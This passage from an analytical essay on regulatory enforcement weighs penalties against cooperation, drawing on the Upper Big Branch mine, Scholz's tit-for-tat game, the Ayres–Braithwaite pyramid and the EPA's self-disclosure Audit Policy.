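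### Did enforcement teach the mine to hide?

Supporters of penalties can argue that a cooperative approach would have achieved nothing here. Managers threatened foremen who stopped production to fix the ventilation, and they would have had the same reason to do so without any inspections. A friendly inspector would have toured the same tidied-up sections and read the same incomplete record book. The hidden records emerged only when the government was investigating 29 deaths and the Justice Department was looking for crimes.

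Someone who favours cooperation could argue that the hundreds of citations MSHA wrote each year led managers to treat every inspector as a threat and organise the mine to keep him ignorant. Bardach and Kagan warned of this kind of resistance. MSHA did not draw this conclusion, but its figures allow a rough check on whether the citations or the concealment came first. The figures below are MSHA's rates for non-fatal injuries that led to lost working days, as the mine reported them and after MSHA's audit.

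| Year | Ordinary citations | Orders for unwarrantable failure | Injury rate reported | Injury rate after audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 148 | 16 | 5.55 | 5.55 |
| 2007 | 269 | 0 | 2.41 | 2.89 |
| 2008 | 189 | 4 | 6.07 | 11.50 |
| 2009 | 460 | 49 | 5.81 | 10.24 |

By 2008 the mine was leaving nearly half of its injuries out of its reports, and miners had already stopped complaining. Enforcement didn't rise sharply until 2009, so that increase can't have started either problem. Four years of figures from one mine can't rule out that earlier disputes with inspectors played a part, and MSHA doesn't say when the advance warnings began. Still, the timing and the threats over lost production make it more likely that managers hid hazards to maintain production than because of how inspectors treated them.

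This case only partly supports penalties, because MSHA had already been using them heavily. Inspectors can cite only what they see, and the guard at the gate largely determined what they saw. Like the workshop owner with his lookout, the company had lowered its chance of getting caught, so each extra inspection had less effect. EHS Today reported that MSHA fined the company about $10 million after the explosion. The disaster makes a stronger case for surprise visits and severe penalties for concealment than for additional ordinary fines.

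### Whose friend the inspector is

Supporters of distance also argue that it encourages workers to talk to inspectors. A forklift driver who knows that his brakes are failing, for example, might see the inspector have coffee in the manager's office and then walk round the warehouse laughing with the manager. Even if he thinks she is honest, he may worry that she will mention the brakes to the manager, who will guess who told her. He may also doubt that she will do more than have another friendly chat with the manager, in which case he would have risked his job for nothing.

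A worker has more reason to trust an inspector who arrives unannounced, speaks to workers alone and has fined the firm before. On this view, penalties help persuade workers that speaking up will have an effect. A regulator that keeps its distance assumes it will gain more information from workers than it loses from managers.

Upper Big Branch is a difficult case for this argument. MSHA was clearly not on friendly terms with management, yet the miners still kept quiet. They feared the managers who controlled their jobs, and evidently didn't expect a hotline or a law against retaliation to protect them. Distance may remove one reason for silence, but workers also need to believe that the inspector can protect them, or that managers won't find out who spoke.

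### What would count against the position

The case for penalties would be much weaker if firms under the same rules complied just as well when penalties became rare, or if injuries did not fall when penalties rose. The case for distance would be weaker if inspectors who had known a firm for years found as many serious violations there as newcomers did, or if workers complained more readily to inspectors who were close to management.

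The case for distance and penalties would be weakened most, as far as information is concerned, if firms disclosed less after penalties increased and inspectors and workers failed to make up the difference. The interviews from New South Wales support only the claim that firms disclosed less after penalties increased.

Earnhart and Glicksman's own study also counts against the position. They surveyed American chemical plants about their dealings with water regulators between 1999 and 2001, and how often the plants audited their own compliance with wastewater limits. Plants with more cooperative relationships audited themselves more often. Frequent audits give a plant more to tell an inspector, though the study did not measure whether plants shared what they found.

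The direction of cause is uncertain, since a well-run plant may get on better with its regulator. Earnhart and Glicksman also defined cooperation broadly. Their measures included whether the regulator always treated the plant fairly and whether the plant usually dealt with the same official. A regulator can be fair and still impose heavy fines, so the result is only limited evidence against penalties. It conflicts more with the demand for distance, because supporters of distance distrust repeated dealings between a plant and the same official.

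## The case for adjusting enforcement to the firm's conduct

### Three reasons for breaking a rule

Pearce and Tombs disagreed with Hawkins about what the typical firm is like. Robert Kagan, who co-wrote *Going by the Book*, and the political scientist John Scholz thought inspectors would do better not to assume a typical firm. When they interviewed American regulators and companies in the late 1970s, they heard three explanations of why firms break rules. A calculating firm expects the violation to pay. A principled objector thinks the rule is unreasonable, at least on its own site. An incompetent firm is willing to comply, but its managers don't know what the law requires or can't get their staff to do it. Penalties suit the calculating firm, negotiation the objector, and teaching the incompetent firm.

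Suppose an inspector finds broken paint room ventilation at three workshops. The first owner has worked out that the repair would cost more than the likely fine. The second has switched to water-based paint and thinks the rule is now pointless. The third hasn't noticed that the fan belt has snapped. If the inspector gives everyone friendly advice, the first owner learns that he can keep saving money by not making the repair. If she fines everyone, she confirms the second owner's low opinion of inspectors and gives the third a reason to say nothing about the next fault he finds.

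Kagan and Scholz concluded that any single style of enforcement backfires on firms that broke the rule for a reason it isn't suited to. But an inspector who finds a broken fan can't see why it was left broken, and an owner who neglected it on purpose will say that he hadn't noticed. A firm's conduct can also change quickly. A Californian official told Kagan and Scholz that his nursing home inspectors treated every visit as a potential prosecution, because a home could go from good to bad within a couple of weeks when its staff changed.

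How a regulator treats one kind of firm can also affect how others behave. Scholz (1984), in *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement*, cites Chester Bowles, who helped to run American price controls during the Second World War. Bowles's impression, which was not based on measurements, was that 20% of firms would obey any rule, 5% would always try to evade it, and the other 75% would obey as long as they believed that the regulator would punish the 5%. On those figures, if a regulator of 1,000 firms let the 50 evaders go unpunished, another 750 could stop obeying.

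### Meeting the same firm again

Scholz proposed that the regulator avoid the problem of diagnosis by responding to what the firm did last time. He modelled enforcement as a game. In each round the firm either complies or evades, and the regulator is either flexible or strict. A flexible regulator overlooks trivial violations and accepts a cheaper method if it works as well as the one in the rulebook. A strict regulator enforces every rule as written. Neither side knows what the other has chosen until the round is over. The table gives the firm's payoffs, using textbook numbers instead of Scholz's dollar costs.

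| | Regulator is flexible | Regulator is strict |
|---|---|---|
| Firm complies | 3 | 0 |
| Firm evades | 5 | 1 |

In a single round, the firm and the regulator face a prisoner's dilemma. The firm does better by evading, whatever the regulator does. It gets 5 instead of 3 from a flexible regulator and 1 instead of 0 from a strict one. The regulator likewise does better by being strict, whatever the firm does. It does best when it is strict with a firm that has gone out of its way to comply, and worst when a firm dupes it into being flexible. So the regulator is strict, the firm evades, and each gets 1 when both could have had 3.

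The result can change if the two expect to meet again and the regulator plays tit for tat. It starts out flexible. After that, it is strict with a firm that evaded in the last round and flexible with a firm that complied. Whether this works on a selfish firm depends on how much the firm cares about later rounds. Let w be the chance of another round, multiplied by what a payoff one round away is worth to the firm as a fraction of the same payoff today. Against tit for tat, the firm can expect the following totals:

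- if it always complies, 3 + 3w + 3w² + … = 3/(1 − w)
- if it always evades, 5 + w + w² + … = 5 + w/(1 − w)
- if it evades and complies by turns, 5 + 0 + 5w² + 0 + … = 5/(1 − w²)

Under tit for tat, complying beats constant evasion when w is above (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or 1/2. It beats alternating between evasion and compliance when w is above (5 − 3)/(3 − 0), or 2/3. For complying to be at least as good as both, w must therefore be at least 2/3. If the firm values future payoffs as much as present ones, the chance of another round must be at least two in three.

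| w | Always complies | Always evades | Takes turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| 0.6 | 7.5 | 6.5 | 7.8 |
| 0.8 | 15.0 | 9.0 | 13.9 |

At 0.6, the firm already loses by always evading, but it can still profit by complying just long enough for the regulator to relax enforcement.

Scholz also worked out when a firm that has been evading would gain by starting to comply. It has to comply for one round under a strict regulator, for a payoff of 0, before its payoff returns to 3. With these payoffs, any firm with w above 2/3 will find that worthwhile. But the regulator has to forgive the firm once it complies. If the regulator stayed strict forever, the firm would get 0 a round for complying and 1 for evading, so it would keep evading.

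Two Californian pollution cases that Scholz investigated suggest that cooperation can cut emissions further for less money. In one district, a firm changed its production process with the agency's tacit consent. This cut emissions by more than the legally required equipment would have done, at a cost of perhaps $2 million a year. In another district, a firm fought a similar rule in court for years, probably spent more than $3 million a year, and achieved a smaller cut. Even the cooperating firm and agency were wary of each other. The firm wrote formal letters about its progress, which the agency would discuss only unofficially, by phone.

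### What the regulator has to see

Scholz's result assumes that the regulator knows by the end of each round whether the firm complied. A regulator can't respond to evasion it hasn't noticed, so a firm that is never caught gets a payoff of 5 each time it evades.

Scholz treats uncertainty about what a firm did as a longer round. Suppose a firm values a payoff a year away at 0.8 of the same payoff today. If the regulator needs two years to find out what the firm did, w falls to 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, just below the threshold of 2/3. A firm that would have complied under yearly checks now does better by cheating every other round.

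Some regulators can't visit each site often. According to figures Scholz quotes from Bardach and Kagan, each OSHA inspector had 1,515 sites to cover, compared with 63 for an inspector of Californian dairies. Even frequent visits won't show inspectors what a firm is doing if the firm can hide it, as the operator of Upper Big Branch did with its lookout and its incomplete record book. Good relations can make such deception easier. Many of the OSHA inspectors Bardach and Kagan interviewed said that a firm had duped them at least once, after past cooperation had made their visits casual.

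Tit for tat therefore needs a good supply of information to work, but the game doesn't give firms the option of reporting their own violations. A firm that does so has both broken the rule and helped the regulator. If the regulator treats the report as evasion and turns strict, the firm will keep quiet next time. If it treats every report as compliance, a firm can break rules freely and confess when it is about to be caught. Scholz expected firms to share newly discovered problems with an agency that was likely to help solve them, but he didn't derive this from the model.

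The regulator also has to be predictable. Scholz noted that after a well-publicised catastrophe, agencies tend to crack down on all firms, whatever their record. When the prosecutions over Gretley began, many mine managers in New South Wales thought they had been cooperating for years. In terms of the game, they felt they had complied and received 0, and they became guarded, much as the model would predict. Tit for tat also does not work on some firms, such as a company close to bankruptcy, which hardly cares about the next round.

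### The enforcement pyramid

Ayres and Braithwaite (1992), in *Responsive Regulation*, took over tit for tat but gave the regulator more than two settings. John Braithwaite, an Australian criminologist, had studied coal mines, drug companies and nursing homes. He and Ian Ayres, an American legal scholar, arranged penalties in a pyramid. Their example has six rungs:

1. The inspector tries to persuade the firm to put the fault right.
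2. The regulator sends a warning letter.
3. It imposes a civil penalty, which is a fine without a criminal conviction.
4. It prosecutes the firm for a crime.
5. It shuts the plant or suspends the firm's licence for a time.
6. It revokes the licence for good.

The regulator normally starts at the bottom of the enforcement pyramid, moves up when the firm doesn't comply and moves back down when it does. The lower layers are wide because most firms are expected to comply at that stage. Norway's offshore regulator had a similar range of options. It preferred dialogue but could halt a platform.

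Intermediate sanctions make the threat of enforcement believable. A regulator whose only power is to take a television station off the air can't use it over a minor breach, and the station knows this. Escalation also discourages stalling. Ayres and Braithwaite cite Langbein and Kerwin, who showed that a firm may gain by holding out even when complying is ultimately in its interest, because negotiation delays the expense and may win concessions. The gain disappears if penalties grow while the firm delays.

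Unlike Scholz, Ayres and Braithwaite don't assume that firms care only about money. One person who ran several nursing homes told the directors of nursing to sort their tasks into those they must, should, could and won't do, and to work down the list until the money ran out. An inspector might persuade a director to move a task higher up the list. A fine might do the same, but a nurse who thinks of herself as a carer may take the threat of one as an insult and stop trying. If neither conscience nor money can persuade a firm to comply, regulators can use the penalties at the top of the pyramid to put it out of business.

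This partly solves the problem of the three workshops. The inspector doesn't have to guess on her first visit why the fan is broken, because she can see how each owner responds. The incompetent owner mends the belt once she points it out. The objector explains about the new paint. The calculating owner promises to fix the fan and doesn't, so she moves to the next level of enforcement. But he gets at least one chance to break the rule without penalty, and his painters breathe the fumes in the meantime. Ayres and Braithwaite concede that starting with persuasion fails against a determined profit-seeker whom the regulator will never meet again.

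Ayres and Braithwaite also argue that the heavier a regulator's most severe sanction is, the less often the regulator will have to use it. Braithwaite and Peter Grabosky had earlier compared 96 Australian regulatory agencies and found that some hardly ever used their enormous powers, such as stopping production on oil rigs or keeping a new drug off the market. Ayres and Braithwaite admit that the data couldn't show how well these agencies achieved their aims. The pattern is weak evidence for their argument, because an agency captured by the industry it regulates would also hardly ever use its powers.

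A regulator can also use the prospect of a heavier penalty to get information. Ayres and Braithwaite describe how the US Securities and Exchange Commission persuaded firms such as Gulf Oil to pay for independent lawyers, who then published reports on the firms' misconduct. A firm that helps with its own punishment in this way can expect to get through it sooner. Such arrangements suit misconduct that the regulator already suspects, but they are less likely to uncover a hazard that nobody outside the firm has thought to ask about.

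### What people tell a friendly inspector

Ayres and Braithwaite argue that an inspector who arrives as a tough law enforcer gets little information, while one who arrives as a friendly persuader gets the information she needs to be tough later. In his fieldwork, Braithwaite saw mine safety directors and directors of nursing take inspectors aside to tell them that head office had refused to pay for a safety improvement. They showed the inspector where the problem was, pointed her to the files that documented it, and said the company would find the money if she insisted. During nursing home inspections in Australia and the United States, someone on the staff almost always gave the inspectors a useful tip-off.

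These informants needed an inspector who was approachable enough to confide in but powerful enough to make head office pay. Ayres and Braithwaite add that some people inform on others because they fear punishment themselves and expect better treatment if they help.

The observations are persuasive, but they don't show what the same people would have told a stern inspector. The best examples also involve managers responsible for safety or care who were at odds with their superiors and wanted the inspector to intervene. A plant manager who is himself responsible for the hazard has no such reason to confide in the inspector. If he tells her something as a friend and she uses it to prosecute him, he probably won't confide in anyone from the agency again.

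### A third party at the table

The long relationships that make tit for tat possible also make it easier for firms to capture their regulators, so that the regulators come to serve the firms' interests. Scholz shows how this could happen, measuring the agency's payoffs in tons of pollution prevented.

| | Agency is flexible | Agency is strict |
|---|---|---|
| Firm complies | 100 | 125 |
| Firm evades | 50 | 75 |

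Suppose the agency gains political support by being flexible and values that support as much as preventing another 26 tons. Being flexible is then worth 126 tons to the agency if the firm complies and 76 if it evades, so the agency prefers to be flexible whatever the firm does. The firm can therefore evade in every round without consequences.

Agencies often try to prevent capture by rotating inspectors or limiting their discretion. Ayres and Braithwaite object that these measures also destroy the familiarity and room for judgement that cooperation needs. They propose tripartism, which brings in a public-interest group as a third player. At a factory this might be a trade union, and at a nursing home a group that speaks for residents. The group would have three rights:

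- to see all the information that the regulator has
- to take part when the regulator and the firm negotiate
- to sue or prosecute the firm on the same terms as the regulator

If an inspector ignored a serious violation, the group could expose her or take the firm to court itself. A firm might try to capture the group too, so Ayres and Braithwaite want rival groups to compete for the seat and want each group's members to have the power to vote out their representative.

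Scholz's model suggests that pressure from people who benefit from regulation can offset pressure from industry, but too much of it can remove firms' reason to cooperate. This happens when lawsuits and bad publicity make it safer for the agency to be strict with every firm.

Tripartism would probably also change what people are willing to say. A union representative could tell the inspector which alarm the night shift switches off, even if the manager left it out. But the manager might not admit to a near miss in front of someone with the power to prosecute. The engineering inspectors in New South Wales kept no minutes of their district meetings so that people would be less afraid to speak. Ayres and Braithwaite describe their case for tripartism as purely theoretical, so it doesn't show whether workers' extra candour would make up for managers' silence.

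### Nursing homes, competition law and Dutch food

Braithwaite and Toni Makkai tested part of the theory on Australian nursing homes. Inspectors rated each home, agreed a plan of action with its managers and returned for a full inspection a year or two later, so the two sides dealt with each other repeatedly, much like the players in Scholz's game. Braithwaite and Makkai asked managers whether the inspectors had treated them as trustworthy, then looked at how compliance had changed by the next inspection. Homes whose managers felt trusted tended to do better.

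This is evidence against the fear that firms will exploit trust. But inspectors may have trusted the managers who were already most determined to improve. The study also measured compliance by the inspectors' own ratings, and an inspector may rate a home more favorably if she trusts its manager. It didn't measure whether trusted managers disclosed more, and it provides more evidence about the bottom of the enforcement pyramid than about what happens when a regulator escalates to tougher measures.

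Vibeke Nielsen and Christine Parker examined the theory more directly by surveying Australian firms about their dealings with the competition and consumer regulator. They found only limited evidence that firms comply better when the regulator adjusts its response to their conduct. The survey relied on the firms' own accounts, and firms don't always describe their violations accurately. It is also hard for tit for tat to succeed in competition law, because most firms deal with the regulator far less often than a mine deals with its inspectors.

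Peter Mascini and Eelco van Wijk found a more basic problem at the Dutch authority for food and consumer product safety. Its inspectors disagreed about the right response to a violation, and firms often misread the style that an inspector intended. Tit for tat depends on each side knowing what the other has just done. Suppose an inspector and a firm both play it, and the firm takes a letter of advice for a threat:

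1. In the next round the firm evades, while the inspector is still flexible.
2. She responds by being strict. The firm has just seen her being flexible, so it complies.
3. The firm responds to her strictness by evading again, just as she responds to its compliance by being flexible.

From then on the firm gets 5 and 0 in alternate rounds, averaging 2.5 instead of 3, although neither side meant to start a conflict. If inspectors disagree with each other, a firm that deals with two of them is even less likely to work out what they are responding to.

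Firms may also resent a penalty they fully understand. *Consequences of tit-for-tat enforcement* (2019) draws on ethnographic studies of compliance and suggests that tit-for-tat enforcement works best where regulators can bring the law into line with people's sense of right and wrong. This is a hypothesis, but it fits the mine managers' anger over the Gretley prosecutions.

Braithwaite has replied to critics by presenting the theory as a flexible set of principles. In a later restatement, he put thinking about the context and listening to the firm ahead of escalation. He also presumes that inspectors should start with persuasion, unless the danger is serious enough to override that presumption. This is a sensible answer to the Dutch findings, because an inspector who listens may discover, before she fines a firm, that it misread her letter. But an inspector with 1,515 sites has very little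 time to listen.

The flexibility also makes the theory harder to test. Ayres and Braithwaite wrote in 1992 that the best strategy depends on context, culture and history, so if escalation fails somewhere, a supporter can always say that the regulator misjudged the context. For a fairer test, a regulator could publish in advance which conduct leads to which level of enforcement, then apply the scheme to a random half of its firms. Researchers could then compare the two halves on compliance and on what managers and workers tell inspectors.

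## Do penalties make firms disclose hazards or hide them?

### Reporting a known violation

In Scholz's game a firm can comply or evade, but it can't own up. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, analysed what happens when it can. In their model, a violator either reports itself and pays a reduced penalty, or keeps quiet and risks an inspection that would bring the full one. A violator that cares only about its average cost reports itself if

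penalty for reporting ≤ chance of detection × full penalty

If a firm that hides a hazard has a 10% chance of being caught and fined $1 million, hiding it costs $100,000 on average. Reporting the hazard is cheaper only if the penalty for reporting is less than that.

A regulator could get more reports by waiving or sharply reducing the penalty for violations that firms report themselves, but firms might then break rules they would otherwise follow. Suppose a firm could save $60,000 by skipping a safety measure. It would comply if the expected penalty were $100,000. But if it could report itself and pay only $20,000, it would skip the measure and come out $40,000 ahead. Kaplow and Shavell therefore recommend setting the penalty for reported violations equal to the expected penalty for unreported ones, or slightly below it, so that the same firms break the rule as before but all of them report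 it.

Suppose 100 out of 1,000 firms break a rule and the regulator inspects 10% of firms at random. Its 100 inspections uncover ten violations on average. If every violator reports itself, the regulator learns of all 100 violations and needs only 90 inspections to keep the chance of inspection at 10% for the other 900 firms. It still has to inspect, because the violators reported themselves only to avoid being caught.

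The regulator controls only part of what a disclosure costs. Suppose neighbours' lawsuits would also cost the firm $150,000 if the hazard became known. A firm that stays silent then has a 10% chance of losing $1.15 million (the $1 million fine plus the lawsuits), for an expected loss of $115,000. This is less than the $150,000 it would lose by reporting, so it keeps quiet even if the regulator waives the whole fine for firms that report. A firm that can hide the evidence has even less reason to report.

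### Whether to look in the first place

Firms often don't know when they have broken the law, though Kaplow and Shavell assume that violators do. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2000), in *Environmental Self-Auditing*, cite Occidental Petroleum's estimate that it had to monitor 140,000 points for leaks at four facilities in Texas. A firm has to pay to find out whether it is breaking the law, and checking creates records that a regulator or a hostile lawyer may later obtain.

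During a costly review of its operations, the brewer Coors discovered that beer spilled in manufacturing was giving off illegal amounts of ethanol. It disclosed the results, and Colorado sought more than $1 million in fines for violations that, according to Pfaff and Sanchirico, the state would never have found by itself.

Suppose a firm, such as a factory checking its pressure valves or an AI developer checking a model for dangerous abilities, can run a $20,000 test that has a 30% chance of revealing a fault. The fault would cost $150,000 to repair and carries a $1 million fine. A penalty waiver spares the firm the fine if it finds, discloses and repairs the fault. Without the waiver, the firm can still be fined for the period before the repair, and its test records raise the chance of detection to 40%.

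| What the firm does | Calculation | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't test, 10% chance of detection | 0.3 × 0.1 × $1,000,000 | $30,000 |
| Doesn't test, 30% chance of detection | 0.3 × 0.3 × $1,000,000 | $90,000 |
| Tests, with a waiver | $20,000 + 0.3 × $150,000 | $65,000 |
| Tests, without a waiver | $20,000 + 0.3 × ($150,000 + 0.4 × $1,000,000) | $185,000 |

Without a waiver, the firm won't test at a 10% or a 30% chance of detection. Testing would cost it $140,000 even if it left the fault unrepaired and faced no further fine for that. With a waiver, it tests at 30% but not at 10%. The break-even point is about 22%, so the waiver leads the firm to test only when detection is a credible threat.

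Doubling the fine to $2 million gives the firm less reason to test if there is no waiver and more reason if there is one. At a 30% chance of detection and without a waiver, the larger fine raises the cost of not testing to $180,000 and the cost of testing to $305,000, so the firm saves $125,000 by staying ignorant, up from $95,000. With a waiver, testing still costs $65,000. People arguing about whether penalties make firms hide hazards often overlook what happens to a firm that comes forward, which determines the answer in this example.

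Pfaff and Sanchirico proposed instead to fine firms more heavily if they didn't investigate. If testing raises the chance of detection from 10% to 40%, a firm that hasn't tested would pay four times the fine, or $4 million, and not testing would cost it $120,000 on average. In their model a repair also removes the firm's liability, so testing costs $65,000 and the firm tests. A firm that investigates avoids the heavier fine whether or not it discloses anything.

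The regulator would need to know how hard each firm had looked for violations, but it usually can't. Pfaff and Sanchirico suggest it could instead consider how the regulator detected the violation, whether the firm disclosed it, and what the firm did to correct it. These indicators are imperfect because a firm that reports nothing may have searched thoroughly and found nothing.

### What the EPA offers

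Under its Audit Policy, the EPA has offered since December 1995 to waive part of the civil penalty for firms that report their own violations. The penalty consists of an amount for the gravity of the violation and an amount that recovers what the firm gained by not complying. The EPA waives all of the gravity amount for a firm that meets nine conditions, and 75% of it for a firm that meets all of them except having found the violation through a systematic search. It can still recover the gain, so a firm that skips a $60,000 safety measure and later reports the violation can't count on keeping the money it saved.

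The agency also promises not to recommend criminal prosecution of firms that meet the conditions, and not to routinely ask for their audit reports. The second promise should reduce the risk of keeping test records.

A firm has to disclose a violation before the EPA or another regulator would probably have found it. It must do so within 21 days of discovery and normally correct the problem within 60. A violation counts as discovered when any employee has good reason to believe that it has occurred. If a technician is afraid to tell the plant manager about a leak, the firm can miss the deadline before its managers have heard of the problem.

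The policy excludes repeat violations and violations that caused serious harm or may have presented an "imminent and substantial endangerment". A firm that finds a storage tank close to bursting therefore can't count on a waiver, although this is the kind of hazard an inspector most needs to hear about. In the example above, testing for such a fault would cost the firm $185,000.

The exclusion has a reasonable purpose, since a firm that expects forgiveness for serious harm has less reason to prevent it. State laws provide some evidence of this. Pfaff and Sanchirico note that by 2000, 21 American states had given firms a legal privilege that restricted the use of their self-audits as evidence, and some had also given them immunity from penalties. Guerrero and Innes compared industries across states from 1989 to 2003 and found that privilege and limited immunity tended to reduce toxic pollution,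 but sweeping immunity increased it. This fits Kaplow and Shavell's warning about making the penalty for reporting too low, though states with sweeping immunity may also have differed in other ways, such as how much political influence their polluters had.

### Who comes forward

Goldberg Segalla's *Changes in EPA Audit Policy Q&A Promotes Voluntary Self-Disclosure*, a law firm's summary of EPA guidance, reports that roughly 28,000 facilities disclosed violations between 1995 and 2020. We can't tell from this count alone whether they came forward because they trusted the agency or because they feared it.

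Research suggests that fear of enforcement makes firms more likely to disclose. Toffel and Short (2007), in *Coming Clean...and Cleaning Up?*, summarise their earlier study, which found that facilities were more likely to disclose after a recent inspection or enforcement action. They were also more likely to do so if the EPA had targeted them in a campaign that combined an offer of leniency with a threat of closer scrutiny. In one such campaign, the agency wrote to small steel mills and described the Audit Policy as a chance to comply before it and the states "begin increased inspections".

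In a 2005 study that Toffel and Short also describe, Stretesky and Gabriel compared companies that had disclosed violations of the Clean Air Act, the main federal law on air pollution, with companies whose violations regulators had uncovered. Companies in industries and regions with many inspections were more likely to have disclosed. Since every company had broken the law, the result can't simply reflect more violations in heavily inspected industries. It might still reflect a difference in the kinds of violation, because some are easier for a company to find and admit.

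Toffel and Short's earlier finding is more open to that objection. Inspectors tend to visit sites where they expect trouble, and such sites have more to disclose. An inspection can also teach managers what the rules require and so help them recognise violations they had overlooked. Still, both studies are consistent with the model's prediction that firms disclose more when they think someone will catch them, and neither supports the view that inspections discourage disclosure. Both concern ordinary environmental enforcement, though, under which most managers never face anything like the Gretley prosecutions.

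### Whether disclosers improve

A disclosure is more useful to a regulator if it shows that the firm is checking its whole operation. Toffel and Short tested this in a 2007 paper by examining what happened under the Clean Air Act after facilities disclosed violations. The facilities improved their compliance records, and regulators paid them less attention, especially if their past records were good.

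An inspector may be more lenient with a facility that has reported its own violations, so fewer recorded violations needn't mean better compliance. In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, a later version of the research, Toffel and Short (2008) looked instead at abnormal events that released toxic pollution, a measure that depends less on inspectors' goodwill. On average, facilities had fewer of these events after they committed to policing themselves, but the evidence of improvement was strong only for facilities that already had clean records.

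Disclosure is a useful sign for some facilities, but it doesn't seem to reform bad ones. Even at good facilities, the disclosure itself may have done little, because managers may have already decided to take pollution more seriously and then both disclosed a violation and improved their equipment.

Toffel and Short call the drop in scrutiny an "inspection holiday". The holiday rewards firms for disclosing violations and frees inspectors to visit other sites, but in the example above it could also remove the firm's reason to keep testing. A firm that tests when it faces a 30% chance of detection will stop if its first disclosure lowers that chance to 10%. A cynical firm could also disclose a few minor violations to get inspectors to look elsewhere. Regulators made that harder by not cutting back significantly on visits to facilities with poor records, though a firm with a clean record could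 still try it.

### How regulators treat chemical plants

Better relations with the regulator might also encourage firms to look for problems. Earnhart and Glicksman surveyed American chemical plants with limits on their wastewater. Of the 1,003 plants they identified, 267 completed most of the survey and 215 answered enough questions for the full analysis. The researchers scored each plant's relationship with its regulator from 0 to 7, with one point for each sign of cooperation, such as always letting inspectors in unannounced. Each extra point went with about 25% more self-audits, after accounting for the plant's size, age and recent inspections.

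About 97% of the plants described their relationship with the regulator as generally cooperative, and only five of the 215 scored 3 or below. The survey therefore mostly compares good relationships with slightly better ones, so it provides little evidence about hostile regulators like the one the New South Wales mines faced after Gretley.

Plants that had received more federal inspections in the previous year audited themselves less often. Earnhart and Glicksman suggest that federal inspectors may be more coercive than the state officials plants usually deal with. But a plant could expect a federal inspection only about once every 24 years, so this result depends on very few visits. In the statistical model that fitted the data best, fines and other enforcement actions had no reliable effect on auditing over the three years as a whole, but in 2001 plants that had faced more of them audited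 more.

*Extent of Cooperative Enforcement* (Earnhart and Glicksman, 2015), a second paper based on the same survey, again found that plants with cooperative relationships generally audited more. But this held only where monitoring and enforcement were fairly weak, and the result appeared to reverse where they were strong. One possible explanation is that a plant that rarely sees an inspector has little reason to audit except goodwill, while a plant that expects to be caught takes a coercive regulator more seriously. If so, how cooperative inspectors should be depends partly on how often they visit.

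These findings are compatible with those on disclosure, because both papers counted audits, and a plant can audit itself regularly without telling the regulator what it finds.

### Serious hazards or late paperwork

A rise in disclosures may do little for safety if firms disclose only trivial violations. According to Toffel and Short, firms disclosed failures to report toxic emissions and to label hazardous materials properly, but also more serious violations, including shipping hazardous waste to unauthorised sites and lacking air pollution equipment.

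Firms seem to disclose mostly minor violations under the EPA's Audit Policy. Pfaff and Sanchirico examined the cases filed under the policy in *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004). According to Toffel and Short's summary, they argue that firms don't report significant violations because the policy is a "bad deal" for them. Winston & Strawn's *EPA Announces Renewed Emphasis on Self-Disclosure of Violations* (2018) shows the same pattern later. Firms made about 545 disclosures a year through the EPA's online system, and over half concerned the federal emergency planning law, which requires sites to tell local authorities about the hazardous chemicals they hold.

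Some of this paperwork matters, because a fire crew arriving at a burning warehouse needs to know whether there is chlorine inside. But a firm can file a missing form for a few hundred dollars, whereas replacing a corroded pipeline might cost millions, and the EPA's waiver covers neither repairs nor lawsuits. The policy also excludes dangerous violations, which keeps out some of the worst cases however honest firms are. And firms that audit themselves carefully may have fewer serious violations to report. The small size of most disclosures is therefore weak evidence that firms are hiding bigger violations, but it shows that the policy has mostly produced information of modest value.

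Convenience has probably increased disclosures too. In 2015, EPA launched its online portal because disclosures were arriving faster than staff could resolve them. The portal automated the handling of routine cases without changing the policy's main conditions. Winston & Strawn report that disclosures rose by 75% over the next three years. Firms' fear of EPA or trust in it seems unlikely to have grown enough in that time to explain the increase.

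### The same waiver with a weaker threat

The text of the EPA's Audit Policy has not changed since 2000, and the agency last revised its guidance on the policy in 2021, according to Mondaq's *How EPA's Audit Policy Can Benefit Compliance Focused Businesses* (2026). But the EPA's approach to enforcement has changed. On 5 December 2025 Craig Pritzlaff, head of its enforcement office, issued a "compliance first" memo. He told staff to seek compliance by the "most efficient, most economical, and swiftest means possible", as quoted in Sidley's *EPA Memo Emphasizes “Compliance First” Enforcement Approach* (2025). The means he recommended include technical help, training and incentives for firms to audit themselves and disclose what they find.

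One EPA staff member told Bogardus that the memo would "stop all meaningful cases in their tracks" (*Trump EPA preaches 'compliance first.' Does that mean enforcement last?*, 2025). Lawyers who spoke to Bloomberg Law were less certain and said the effect would depend on how the agency put the memo into practice (*EPA Shift to Prioritize Compliance Seen Easing Enforcement Focus*, 2025). By September 2026, Aldhous was describing a retreat from enforcement (*The Trump EPA Is a Toothless Friend of Polluting Industries, Analysis Shows*, 2026).

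The models predict that firms will test and disclose less if they now expect fewer inspections or smaller fines, even though the waiver is as generous as before. In the worked example, the firm would stop testing if the chance of detection fell from 30% to 20%. Supporters of cooperation would expect the opposite, because a friendlier agency should make managers less afraid of what an audit might find.

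Firms also have to guess how a future administration will treat the records they create now. Mondaq's *Environmental Self-Audits* (2026) recommends auditing while the federal government favours it, but warns that the EPA's protection is discretionary and can change with the president. A manager who remembers Coors may decide not to rely on a policy that could last only a few years.

The number of disclosures alone doesn't show whether penalties make firms disclose hazards or hide them, because it also depends on how often firms break rules and how well the agency promotes its disclosure policy.

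### Finding what firms keep quiet

None of these researchers could count the hazards that firms failed to disclose. Toffel and Short knew which facilities had come forward, but not what the others had found or overlooked. Stretesky and Gabriel could include companies that hadn't disclosed only if a regulator had caught them. The EPA's own evaluation was even weaker. *Consequences of Environmental Self-Policing* describes it as a voluntary 1999 survey of a few companies that had already disclosed. They were generally pleased, but their answers can't explain why other companies didn't disclose.

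An experiment could answer the question much better. The EPA already sends firms letters warning of more inspections. It could send them to a random half of, say, 2,000 similar plants, then carry out the inspections. Separately, it could offer a random half of the same plants a waiver for some dangerous faults that the Audit Policy now excludes, if nobody has been hurt and the plant makes the fault safe at once. Some plants would then get only the threat, some only the waiver, some both and some neither.

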